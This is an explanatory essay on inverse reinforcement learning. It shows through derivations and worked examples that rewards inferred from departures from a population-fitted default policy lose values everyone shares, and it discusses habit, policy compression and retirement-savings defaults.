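# How shared human values disappear when rewards are inferred from departures from a population-wide default policy

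## Inferring a person's reward from departures from a default policy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from a record of their behaviour, such as a year of trips to work. A reward is a number for how much the person values an action or an outcome, and an IRL method looks for the rewards that best explain the record. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000. Economists were already working on a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice, and the two fields have arrived at much the same formulas, as Rawat and Rust show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

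The same action can come from many motives, so every IRL method needs an assumption about how a person's wants lead to their actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. One family of behavioural models starts from a default policy, which is how a person would behave if no reward moved them away from it. The method compares the person's behaviour with the default and treats the difference as reward. If the default comes from everybody's behaviour, a value that everybody holds cancels out of the comparison.

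### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

Imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, skips the reward and trains a program to do what people do. This is simpler than inferring a reward, and for some purposes it is enough. Skalse and Abate point out that when IRL is only a tool for imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the real ones. But their accuracy is very important when the aim is to learn what a person wants.

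An inferred reward can also be applied to situations that the record does not cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax hardly varied, past sales could not directly show what Danes would buy under a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated the preferences behind the purchases and computed what would happen at other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only copied how people shopped under the old tax could not have predicted these effects. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) makes the same point about robots, for which a learned reward still works when the dynamics change and the same action starts to have different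 effects.

The other attraction is performance beyond the human level. In chess everyone knows the reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs that maximise it by playing against themselves have passed the best human players. Copies tend to fall short of the people they copy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, discuss Maia, a family of chess programs that learn only to predict human moves. The version that learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their level in all but the fastest games. (The weakest versions seem to outplay their models, probably because averaging over many players washes out individual blunders.)

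Unlike chess, most tasks have no rule for scoring the result, and nobody knows how to write down the reward for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

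### The choice model

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Take a woman who gets to work by car, bus or bicycle, and suppose that her default policy, written π₀, is to drive on 60% of days, take the bus on 30% and cycle on 10%. Suppose too that she gets a reward of 1 from the bus, where she can read, and 0 from the car and the bicycle. (The numbers are invented.) A pure reward maximiser would take the bus every day. The model instead has her choose the policy π that maximises

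expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, here the policy π, departs from another, the default policy π₀. It is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over actions a, weighted by each action's probability under π. It is zero when the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. The regularisation strength λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of KL divergence, so a larger λ favours staying closer to the default.

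With λ = 1, the commuter who sticks to her default gets an expected reward of 0.30 and pays nothing. Taking the bus every day gets her a reward of 1, but the departure costs 1.20, for a net of −0.20. The best she can do lies in between, at a net of 0.42, and a short formula gives the policy that achieves it:

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z.

π₀(a) is the probability of the action under the default policy, and exp(r(a)/λ) is a multiplier that grows with the reward. Z is the sum of the products of these two factors over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the default policy as the prior and the multiplier as the evidence.

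| | Default π₀ | Reward r | exp(r/λ) | Product | Chosen π | log(π/π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.396 | −0.416 |
| Bus | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.538 | +0.584 |
| Bicycle | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.066 | −0.416 |

The proof takes a few lines. Call the policy in the formula q. Substituting π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) = Z · q(a) into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

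λ · log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ q).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the best policy.

A high λ keeps behaviour close to the default and a low λ lets reward dominate. The commuter takes the bus on 34% of days at λ = 5, barely more than by default, and on 76% at λ = 0.5. For any λ above zero, an action with a default probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the reward only multiplies the default probability.

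*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives the penalty for leaving a default policy from the effort of deliberation. It models a decision as a search in which options come to mind at random, with the default probabilities, until one lands in a target set. If a fraction p of the draws would hit the target, the search takes 1/p draws on average. The paper requires the penalty for a search to vary continuously with p, rise as the target gets rarer, and add up when someone narrows the options in stages. Only a multiple of −log p meets all of these conditions, and the KL penalty follows from it.

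The commuter can produce exactly the probabilities in the table by drawing options from her default. If she draws the bus, she keeps it. If she draws the car or the bicycle, she keeps it about 37% of the time and otherwise draws again. This takes 1.8 draws on average.

The model can be used without believing that commuters literally do this. Discrete-choice economists derive a closely related formula by assuming that people always choose the best option, but for reasons that are only partly visible to an observer, so their choices look random. In machine learning, the penalty is often just a design decision. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) describes the objective as maximising reward while staying close to a reference behaviour, and *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (2019) calls π₀ a "default or habitual policy". These justifications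 differ quite a lot in what they take the default to be, but the algebra is the same.

### Running the model backwards

So far the reward was known and the behaviour followed from it. IRL needs the opposite direction. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r(a) = λ · log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + λ · log Z.

The inferred reward of an action is therefore, up to a constant, λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability of taking it to the default policy's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, gives the same identity with β in place of λ. Ortega and colleagues describe deliberation as turning prior choice probabilities into new ones, with the relative changes reflecting the agent's preferences.

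The constant λ · log Z is the same for every action in a given situation. The observer does not know it, because computing Z requires the unknown rewards, and cannot infer it from behaviour either. If 10 is added to the commuter's reward for all three modes of travel, each product in the table grows by the same factor, as does Z, so every probability stays the same. Her choices therefore cannot reveal whether she loves or loathes all three. The observer can still recover the difference in reward between two actions, because the constant cancels on subtraction. In the table, 0.584 − (−0.416) = 1.0, which is exactly how much more she values the bus than the car.

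The car's figure of −0.416 means that she drives less often than she would under her default policy. It does not mean that she dislikes driving, which has a reward of zero in the example. The observer also cannot compare the figures for a dry Monday with those for a wet Tuesday, because each situation has its own constant.

The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because only the ratio r/λ enters the formula. A reward of 2 with λ = 2 produces the same behaviour as a reward of 1 with λ = 1, so the analyst has to fix λ or estimate it by other means.

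The inferred reward depends on the default as much as on the behaviour. If we keep the commuter's observed choices but replace her default with one that gives each mode a probability of one third, the inferred reward for the bus is now only 0.31 higher than for the car, and the reward for the car is 1.79 higher than for the bicycle. Under the earlier default, the car and the bicycle had equal rewards.

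In practice, the inversion means estimating the person's policy from data and then taking the logarithm. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses ordinary behaviour cloning for the first step. If actions have later consequences, the logarithm reflects both immediate and expected future reward, and a further calculation has to separate them. In an early version of the approach, Dvijotham and Todorov's *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010) used the "passive dynamics", the way a system moves when nobody is steering it, as the default and recovered a cost function from the difference between this default and observed behaviour. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) places this sort of inference in a wider framework that also covers biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge of the environment.

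### Where the default comes from

The simplest default is a uniform distribution, which gives every available action the same probability. Then π₀ is a constant, and the inferred reward reduces to λ · log π(a) plus a constant, which is the form *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses. Jacob and colleagues note that in games a uniform default leads to quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of imperfect players in which the probability of an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one. A uniform default needs no data, but it cannot separate habit from reward. If the commuter drives mostly because the car keys hang by the door, the method counts that habit as reward.

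The default policy can also be a model of the person's own habits. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) finds that the default that serves a decision-maker best across many situations is their own average behaviour over those situations. Rewards then appear as departures from what the person usually does. Such a model needs a lot of data from each person. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) adapted Maia to individual players and got clear gains for those with at least 5,000 recorded games, but for many players with only 1,000 games the general model predicted better, probably because the personal one had overfitted. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports that earlier methods of this kind need 5,000 to 10,000 games per player.

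Newer methods need far fewer games. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), Maia4All can model a player from as few as 20 of their games. It starts from a model of the whole population and enriches it with prototype players who contributed around 2,500 games each.

The remaining option is the population-fitted default, which an analyst estimates from the pooled behaviour of many people. Data for this are plentiful. Each of the Maia models that Jacob and colleagues used had learned from roughly 10 million games within one band of player ratings, and the models' choices matched the human's move 51 to 53% of the time. *Amadeus* (2026) cites 57.1% for the more recent Maia-3, though not necessarily on comparable games.

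A default of this kind also works well inside the choice model, at least in the forward direction, where the reward is known. Jacob and colleagues added a search for winning moves to Maia and kept the resulting policy close to Maia's original one. (Their chess search corresponds to a KL penalty with the policies reversed, so the exponential formula does not describe it exactly.) Prediction improved by 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100 and by 1.1 points for those around 1900. The best setting gave the default less weight for the stronger players, as one would expect if they plan more.

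*AssistanceZero* (2025) ran a similar comparison on people building houses in the video game Minecraft. It measured prediction by cross entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what people did. Two pure reward maximisers scored 12.23 and 6.85, and they built much faster than any human. An imitation model fitted to the pooled actions of the human players scored 1.89, but it finished only 41% of the house in ten minutes, while the people finished 80%. A model that used this imitation model as its default and added the reward for building scored 1.98 and finished 75%. The training data came from only five people, but the gap between 1.98 and 6.85 is wide.

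When a person's record is short, an analyst has good reason to use the population's behavior as the default policy for inferring their rewards. The person's inferred reward for an action is then the usual constant plus λ times the logarithm of a ratio: how often they choose the action divided by how often people in general choose it.

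## Why a value that everyone holds cancels out

People in general also act on their rewards, so the denominator of that ratio already reflects those rewards. If nearly everyone helps a neighbour in trouble because they care about the neighbour, helping is common in the pooled record. A woman who cares as much as the others helps as often as they do, so her ratio is close to one and its logarithm is close to zero. The method therefore infers no reward for helping, either for her or for everybody else.

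No published paper or forum post seems to derive this failure. The derivation here needs only the standard choice formula and an average over people.

### The derivation

Split the reward of each person i into a shared reward c, which is the same for everyone, and an individual reward dᵢ:

rᵢ(a) = c(a) + dᵢ(a).

Suppose that without any reward everyone would follow the same policy h. This is the habit component, the part of common behaviour that comes from habit, cost or convention. The choice formula then gives person i the policy

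πᵢ(a) = h(a) · exp(c(a)/λ) · exp(dᵢ(a)/λ) / Zᵢ.

The first two factors are the same for everyone, so they come out of the average when an analyst pools the population's behaviour:

π₀(a) = h(a) · exp(c(a)/λ) · m(a),

where m(a) is the average of exp(dᵢ(a)/λ)/Zᵢ over all the people. The population-fitted default therefore contains the habit and the shared reward multiplied together. Using it to infer person i's reward gives

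λ · log(πᵢ(a)/π₀(a)) = dᵢ(a) − λ · log m(a) − λ · log Zᵢ.

The division removes both h and c. The analyst wanted to remove h, because the default is meant to keep habit out of the inferred reward, but c enters the formula in exactly the same way, so it cancels too. Two terms remain beside dᵢ. The first, λ · log m(a), adjusts for the population's individual tastes and is the same for every person, and the second is the usual constant.

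Strictly speaking, c can still have a faint indirect influence. Each Zᵢ depends on it, and the Zᵢ determine how much each person's tastes count in m(a). Even this disappears if the analyst averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves, which makes the default a geometric mean (rescaled to add up to one). The inferred reward is then

dᵢ(a) − d̄(a) + a constant,

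where d̄(a) is the average individual reward for the action. Averaged over the population, the inferred rewards come to the same constant for every action, whatever c is. Taken together, people appear to want nothing in particular.

The ordinary average has a similar property, and this one holds however people make their choices. For every action a, the ratios πᵢ(a)/π₀(a) average to exactly one across the population, because π₀(a) is the average of the πᵢ(a). One person can help more often than the default only if somebody else helps less often, so the ratios can't show that everybody favours an action.

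The inversion formula is sound when the behaviour started from the default. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how this works in language-model training, where the default is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which it learns from example answers. Later training does start from that model. In the derivation, however, people started from h, not from the average of their own finished behaviour. Dividing by h would recover c + dᵢ in full, but the pooled record contains only the product of h and the effect of c.

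The closest published account of this mechanism is in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, which puts it to good use. The paper trains a default policy alongside an agent and hides some information from the default, such as the agent's current goal. The default then learns the agent's average behaviour over all the goals, which is whatever is useful regardless of the goal. For example, a simulated body has to walk to reach any target, so the default learns to walk. A default fitted to a population likewise has no information about whose behaviour it is predicting, so it learns whatever suits everyone.

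*Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) trains policies for several tasks at once and penalises each for departing from a shared policy. The shared policy that fits best is the average of the task policies. In one version, one network holds the shared policy and a separate network for each task holds only that task's adjustment to it. This loses nothing, because the system always uses the two together. But an analyst who infers rewards from departures from a population-fitted default keeps the adjustment and discards the shared part.

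Teh and colleagues also consider the case of a single task, where the best shared policy is the task policy itself and the penalty is zero. For inference, this is a population of one. Her behaviour is the default, so every log-ratio is zero and none of her rewards can show. (*Distral* can also raise the default to a power α below one. Dividing by this weaker default would leave a fraction 1 − α of the shared reward in the result, together with the same fraction of the habit.)

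### Helping, concerts and museums

Suppose everyone in a population spends each free evening helping someone, going to a concert or visiting a museum. Everyone has a reward of 4 for helping. Half of them, the concert-goers, have a reward of 1 for the concert and 0 for the museum. For the other half, the museum-goers, these two rewards are swapped. Let λ = 1 and let the habit be uniform, so that without any reward each activity would take up a third of the evenings.

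| | Help | Concert | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert-goer's true reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Concert-goer's choices | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Museum-goer's choices | 93.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Population-fitted default | 93.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Concert-goer's inferred reward | 0 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Choices from inferred reward, uniform default | 33.3% | 48.7% | 17.9% |

The inferred rewards fully preserve the concert-goer's preference for the concert over the museum, since 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, but her reward for helping disappears. She values an evening of helping three points above a concert, yet the concert has the higher inferred reward.

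The concert-goer's inferred rewards of 0, 0.38 and −0.62 do not depend on the shared value of 4 for helping. They would be the same if everyone valued helping at 40. They would also be the same if everyone valued it at −4, although people would then help on only about 0.5% of evenings. In this population, the method cannot distinguish whether everyone loves helping or hates it.

Now suppose that a program acts on her behalf, using the inferred rewards with the same λ but starting from a uniform default. It helps on 33% of evenings, as often as if it picked activities at random. From any default that treats concerts and museums equally, the program helps exactly as often as that default does, because the inferred rewards don't push it towards or away from helping. Measured by her true rewards, her own choices earn an average of 3.79 an evening and the program's earn 1.82. A program that dropped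 the default and maximised the inferred reward would go to a concert every evening and earn 1.

The size of the error follows from the derivation. With a uniform habit, for any two actions a and b,

inferred difference = true difference − λ · log(π₀(a)/π₀(b)).

The population helps about 29 times as often as it visits museums. The logarithm of that ratio, 3.38, is subtracted from the true difference of 4, leaving 0.62. Concerts and museums are equally popular, so the correction between them is zero and the one-point preference is recovered correctly. If the population had chosen concerts more often than museums, that difference would be wrong too.

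### The person who does not share the value

The correction is the same for everyone, including people whose behaviour did not influence it. For example, a woman might join the population with rewards of 0 for helping, 1 for concerts and 0 for museums. If the population is large enough, she does not noticeably change the default. She is indifferent between helping and museums, so she spends 21% of her evenings on each and the other 58% at concerts.

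Her inferred rewards are −1.49 for helping, 2.89 for concerts and 1.89 for museums. These imply that she prefers the museum to helping by 3.38, although she values the two equally. A program that optimised these rewards from a uniform default would help on 0.9% of evenings, whereas she helps on 21%.

This can happen even to someone who cares a good deal about helping. A person with rewards of 3, 1 and 0 helps on 84% of evenings. Because the population's figure is 93.6%, the method infers that she prefers going to the museum by 0.38.

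### Values that most people hold

Few values are universal, and a value that only some people hold cancels in part. A simpler choice, between helping and not helping, shows how much. Some people have a reward of 4 for helping, the rest have 0, and nobody has any reward for not helping. As before, λ = 1 and the habit is uniform.

| Share who value helping | Population helps | Inferred reward for helping, those who value it | Inferred reward for helping, the rest |
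|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 3.81 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 74.1% | 2.95 | −1.05 |
| 90% | 93.4% | 1.35 | −2.65 |
| 99% | 97.7% | 0.24 | −3.76 |
| 100% | 98.2% | 0.00 | |

The inferred rewards are relative to not helping. In the rows with both kinds of people, the two figures differ by 4, so the method gets the difference between the groups right, but the level of both figures changes with the share of people who value helping. When one person in ten values helping, the method assigns almost all of the reward to the people who hold that value. When nine in ten do, it assigns them about a third of it, and the rest appears as a dislike of helping among the minority, who are in fact neutral.

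Everyone can also hold the same value but to different degrees. When the default is built from averaged logarithms, a person's inferred reward is her actual reward minus the population's mean. If people value helping at 4 on average and one man values it at 3, his inferred reward for helping is −1 compared with an action that everyone values equally, as if he were against helping.

Which values count as shared depends on whose behaviour goes into the default. A Maia chess model is trained on games by players in one rating band. Practically all of them want to win, so the model's predictions already reflect that aim. A player's departures from the model for her band would mostly reflect her taste in openings, her skills and how much more or less than her peers she cares about the result. An aim common to one band would drop out of the comparison even if players in other bands lacked it.

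### Choices with later consequences

In the examples so far, no choice affected later ones. When actions have later consequences, the log-ratio also includes expected future reward, even if the default is right.

Let V(s) be the value of a situation s, meaning the total a person can expect to get from there on, counting the cost of departing from the default. An action's advantage is the total to expect after taking it minus V(s). Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive for language models that

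λ · log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the situation that the action leads to and π(a|s) is the probability of the action in situation s. The right-hand side is the advantage. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) writes it directly as the difference between the two log-probabilities. For a one-off choice there is no V(s′), and V(s) is the constant λ · log Z.

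Suppose a woman can spend this week on a dull first-aid course, with a reward of −1, or going to concerts, with a reward of 1. If she takes the course, she will spend next week volunteering on an ambulance, which she values at 4. Otherwise next week is worth 0. The course leads to a total of 3 and the concerts to a total of 1, so the course's log-ratio is 2 points higher, though its immediate reward is 2 points lower. Next week she has nothing left to decide, so whatever she does has probability one under both her policy and the default, and its log-ratio is zero. The course therefore gets all the credit for the ambulance work, even though that work was her only reason for taking the course.

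If the default policy is fitted to the whole population, the course can also lose its inferred reward. When everyone values ambulance work and takes the course for that reason, taking the course matches the default, so neither the course nor the work receives any inferred reward.

A preference that does not cancel out may still be either a means or an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. If Alice eats more vegetables than most people, comparing her with the population does not show why. She may enjoy them more than others do, care more about her health, or believe more strongly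 that vegetables are healthy.

Confusing means with ends can lead to very bad results. Marklund and colleagues construct an environment with three states. In the common state an agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. In the middle state the agent gets −1 for every step, and it can stay there or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 1%, an agent that always moves on reaches the goal about once in 102 steps and averages 0.97 a step. Suppose the estimated reward is correct except in the middle state, where it is 5 instead of −1 because that state leads to the goal. By this estimate, staying in the middle state yields 5 a step and moving on averages only 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 a step, the worst that any policy can get. Marklund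 and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value leads to this result once M is large enough and ε small enough.

The same thing has happened in a real experiment. Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games using rewards learned from people's choices between clips of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The program climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there, as Van Roy describes in *Reward Learning* (2025).

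Mistaking an exact advantage for reward is safer than mistaking the value of a state for reward. When the advantages are added up along any sequence of actions, the V terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving the true rewards plus the value at the end minus the value at the start. The woman's log-ratios therefore still correctly favour the course and then the ambulance over the concerts by 2 points. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, prove the corresponding result for agents without a default, that an exact advantage function used as a reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. They find that the danger comes from estimation errors. If the estimated advantages add up to a positive number along a path that ends where it began, a program can repeat that path forever to collect more reward.

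An analyst can easily lose this protection. Each situation has its own unknown constant, which in a sequential problem is V(s). If the analyst compares actions only within situations and then attributes the differences to the states those actions lead to ("having a first-aid certificate is good"), V(s) drops out and V(s′) remains. Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning rewards from people's choices does this when it compares single steps from the same state. With unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant.

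A population-fitted default removes the protection in another way, by subtracting an amount that depends on the action as well as the situation and does not cancel along a path. If everyone takes the first-aid course, both two-week plans have a total log-ratio of zero, and the true 2-point difference between them is lost.

### When the loss matters

The loss is harmless if a program uses the inferred reward with the same default, the same λ and the same environment. The choice formula then gives

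π₀(a) · exp(log(πᵢ(a)/π₀(a))) = πᵢ(a),

which is the person's own behaviour. The program helps on 93.6% of evenings because the default restores what the subtraction took out.

This makes the failure hard to notice. If an analyst checks the method by predicting the person's behaviour in the original setting, its predictions will be perfect, given enough data. They would be just as good with any other default that gives every action some probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a version of this for a uniform default, showing that the logarithm of a person's policy, used as a reward, explains their behaviour, whatever it is. It also proves that this trivial reward is good enough for comparing policies, as long as the environment and the weight on future rewards stay the same.

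Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Uncertainty about a reward is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Reproducing the original behaviour passes this test, but imitation can do that without a reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) adds a third reason for learning a reward, besides outperforming people and coping with new environments, which is that someone has to be able to interpret it. None of these three uses meets the conditions under which losing the shared value is harmless.

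To outperform people, a program has to act differently from them. It can drop the default, which means sending the concert-goer to a concert every evening, or keep the default and lower λ.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes optimising a policy in a test environment as the typical use of an inferred reward. A population's record may not cover that environment. The default must then come from another source, which in the example also determines how often the program helps. Advantages can also go out of date. If the ambulance service stops requiring a certificate, a program that has mistaken the advantage of the course for a reward will keep sending the woman to first-aid courses. Skalse and colleagues prove a more drastic result for rewards that can depend on the next state as well as on the action. Whatever expected values one chooses for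 the actions whose consequences have changed, one of the rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well will assign those values.

A person can misread the inferred rewards without using any program. A psychologist who reads the concert-goer's inferred rewards would conclude that she is fond of music and has no feelings about helping people. The psychologist would also conclude that the woman who is merely indifferent to helping is strongly averse to it.

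The subtraction doesn't distort comparisons between people, because it is the same for everyone. The inferred rewards correctly show that the concert-goer values helping 4 points more, relative to the museum, than the woman who is indifferent does. A booking service that offers only concerts and museums can also use the inferred rewards safely in this population, because the two are equally popular. If it also offered helping, it would need the shared reward too. Adding λ · log π₀(a) back to each inferred reward would restore the shared reward, but it would also add back the effect of habit.

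## The view that the default is habit and only departures show reward

Adding the default back in would be a mistake if most of the behavior people share is habit. Thinking takes effort, and many decisions do not matter enough to justify it. A man who drives to work by the same road every day may have no opinion of that road. He took it on his first morning and has never had a reason to compare it with another. If it floods, or if he starts a job where ten minutes matter, he will think about the route and perhaps change it. On this view, such departures reveal what he wants, because he would not make the effort without a reason. An analyst who inferred reward from the routine itself would conclude that he likes the road, and that he wants everything else he does out of habit.

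### Defaults in models of costly thinking

*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) models the effort of thinking as a KL penalty for leaving "an initial default policy". A follow-up, *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012), treats the decision-maker as a physical machine whose state changes when it computes.

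In this theory the default is a starting assumption. The formula works with any distribution as the default, whether or not it matches anyone's past behaviour.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, use a default policy to explain how a brain could plan with little computation. The best action now depends on the best action later, so a change of goal normally means planning again from scratch. In their model, the brain keeps a map of where its default policy tends to lead and reuses that map when the goal changes. The resulting choices are nearly optimal but slightly biased towards the default, and Piray and Daw connect this bias with habits and the effort of overriding them. The default in their model is a single brain's own policy, not an estimate of what people in general do.

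Policy compression, a theory that Samuel Gershman and his colleagues have developed, is more specific about where the default comes from. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, define the complexity of a policy as the mutual information between situations and actions, which is the amount that a person's action reveals about the situation she is in. Somebody who does the same thing everywhere has a policy of zero complexity and needs to remember nothing. If there is a limit on complexity, the best policy is

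π(a|s) = P(a) · exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Z(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward of action a in situation s, and β is 1/λ. This is the choice formula again, with P(a) as the default. P(a) is the person's own average behaviour, the share of all her choices, over all her situations, that go to action a.

A small example shows how this default can help an analyst. A woman sees one of three pictures, each equally often, and presses a red or a blue key. Red earns her 1 point for the first two pictures, and blue earns her 1 point for the third. The wrong key earns nothing, and λ is 0.5. Her choices depend on her average rate of pressing red, which in turn depends on her choices, and the two are consistent when that rate is 72%.

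| | First or second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct key | Red | Blue |
| How often she presses it | 95% | 74% |
| True difference in reward, correct key minus wrong key | 1 | 1 |
| Inferred difference, uniform default | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Inferred difference, her own average as default | 1.00 | 1.00 |

She habitually presses red, so with a uniform default the analyst wrongly concludes that she cares almost three times as much about getting the first two pictures right as the third. Dividing by her own average removes the habit and recovers the reward exactly. This works even though her average depends on the rewards for pressing each key, because her choices start from that average.

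### An experiment with pictures and keys

Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people online. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. They usually had two seconds to respond, and they earned money for correct answers. Each of the three tasks compared two conditions with the same average and maximum reward.

In the most direct test, one condition gave each picture its own correct key. In the other, one key was correct for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was rewarded just as reliably. Someone who cared only about reward would have no reason to prefer either key for those two pictures, but participants preferred the shared one, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34 (the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people). They showed no such preference when every picture had its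 own key. Their policies were also slightly simpler in the shared-key condition, yet they earned considerably more reward.

Another task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Two pictures shared a correct key and the third had a different one. Under time pressure, participants' policies became simpler (effect size 0.50), and participants pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, where it was a mistake (effect size 0.32). The corresponding mistakes on the other two pictures did not become more common. This matches what the habit view predicts, which is that people in a hurry fall back on their routine and press the usual key even when it is wrong.

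In the remaining task, people saw one picture 90 times and each of the others 30 times. When they made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they favoured the common picture's key, but only slightly (0.25 and 0.15). Lai and Gershman compared these results with two standard learning models that do not penalise complexity, one of which included a limited working memory. Neither model predicts the preference for the habitual key. The effects are modest, and pressing keys for points is very different from choosing a career, but the experiment establishes that people can favour an action for a reason other than its reward in the current situation.

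Research on animals estimates the default in the same way. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* studied mice that turned a wheel to report which side of a screen showed a pattern, and estimated the average behaviour separately for each session.

### Measuring the limits of a decision-maker

If limited thinking leaves traces in behaviour, an analyst can try to measure it. In inverse decision modelling, Jarrett and colleagues reverse the usual approach in IRL: the analyst specifies the reward in advance and infers how the decision-maker falls short of maximising it. One inferred quantity, α, is the penalty for departing from a prior policy, the same quantity as λ. Two others describe how optimistic the person's beliefs about the world are and how readily those beliefs adapt to surprising evidence.

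Their simulated doctors can keep testing a patient or stop and give a diagnosis. Each test subtracts 1 point and is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 36. Two of the doctors stop too early, the first because he reads too much into the test results and the second because she needs too little evidence. When Jarrett and colleagues applied ordinary IRL to the two doctors' records, it estimated the loss from a wrong diagnosis at about 2.7 times the gain from a correct one for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second. The true ratio is 3.6 for both. Ordinary IRL therefore made two different failings of judgement look like the same lack of concern about misdiagnosis, while inverse decision modelling distinguished them.

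This supports the habit view's objection to reading too much reward into behaviour, but it gives less support to any particular default. Jarrett and colleagues mention "baseline clinical guidelines" as an example of a prior policy, but they use a uniform one both in the simulation and in their analysis of when clinicians ordered brain scans for 1,737 people in a long-running Alzheimer's study. Their α therefore measures how heavily departures from random choice are penalised, and they do not test a default fitted to what doctors usually do.

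Guidelines would also be an odd example of habit without value, since their writers intend them to help patients. Using them as the default causes no trouble in inverse decision modelling, because the analyst has already included patients' welfare in the reward. But an analyst who had to infer the reward from the same default would conclude that a doctor who followed the guidelines perfectly had no medical aims.

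### Saving for retirement by inertia

The best evidence of inertia on a large scale comes from pensions. Many US employers offer a retirement savings plan known as a 401(k). Under automatic enrolment, an employee contributes at a preset rate unless he opts out. (The preset rate is a default option, meaning what happens to someone who does nothing, and not a default policy.)

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a company before and after it introduced automatic enrolment. Participation was significantly higher afterwards, and a substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled participants kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset investment fund. Few employees hired before the change had chosen that combination. An analyst who inferred the new employees' preferences directly from their contributions would have to conclude that automatic enrolment had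 changed what they wanted from their investments.

Randomised evidence also supports this view. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as adding 50% to employees' savings would have. After further experiments, they attributed the effect largely to the mental cost of thinking through savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to overweight immediate costs and benefits.

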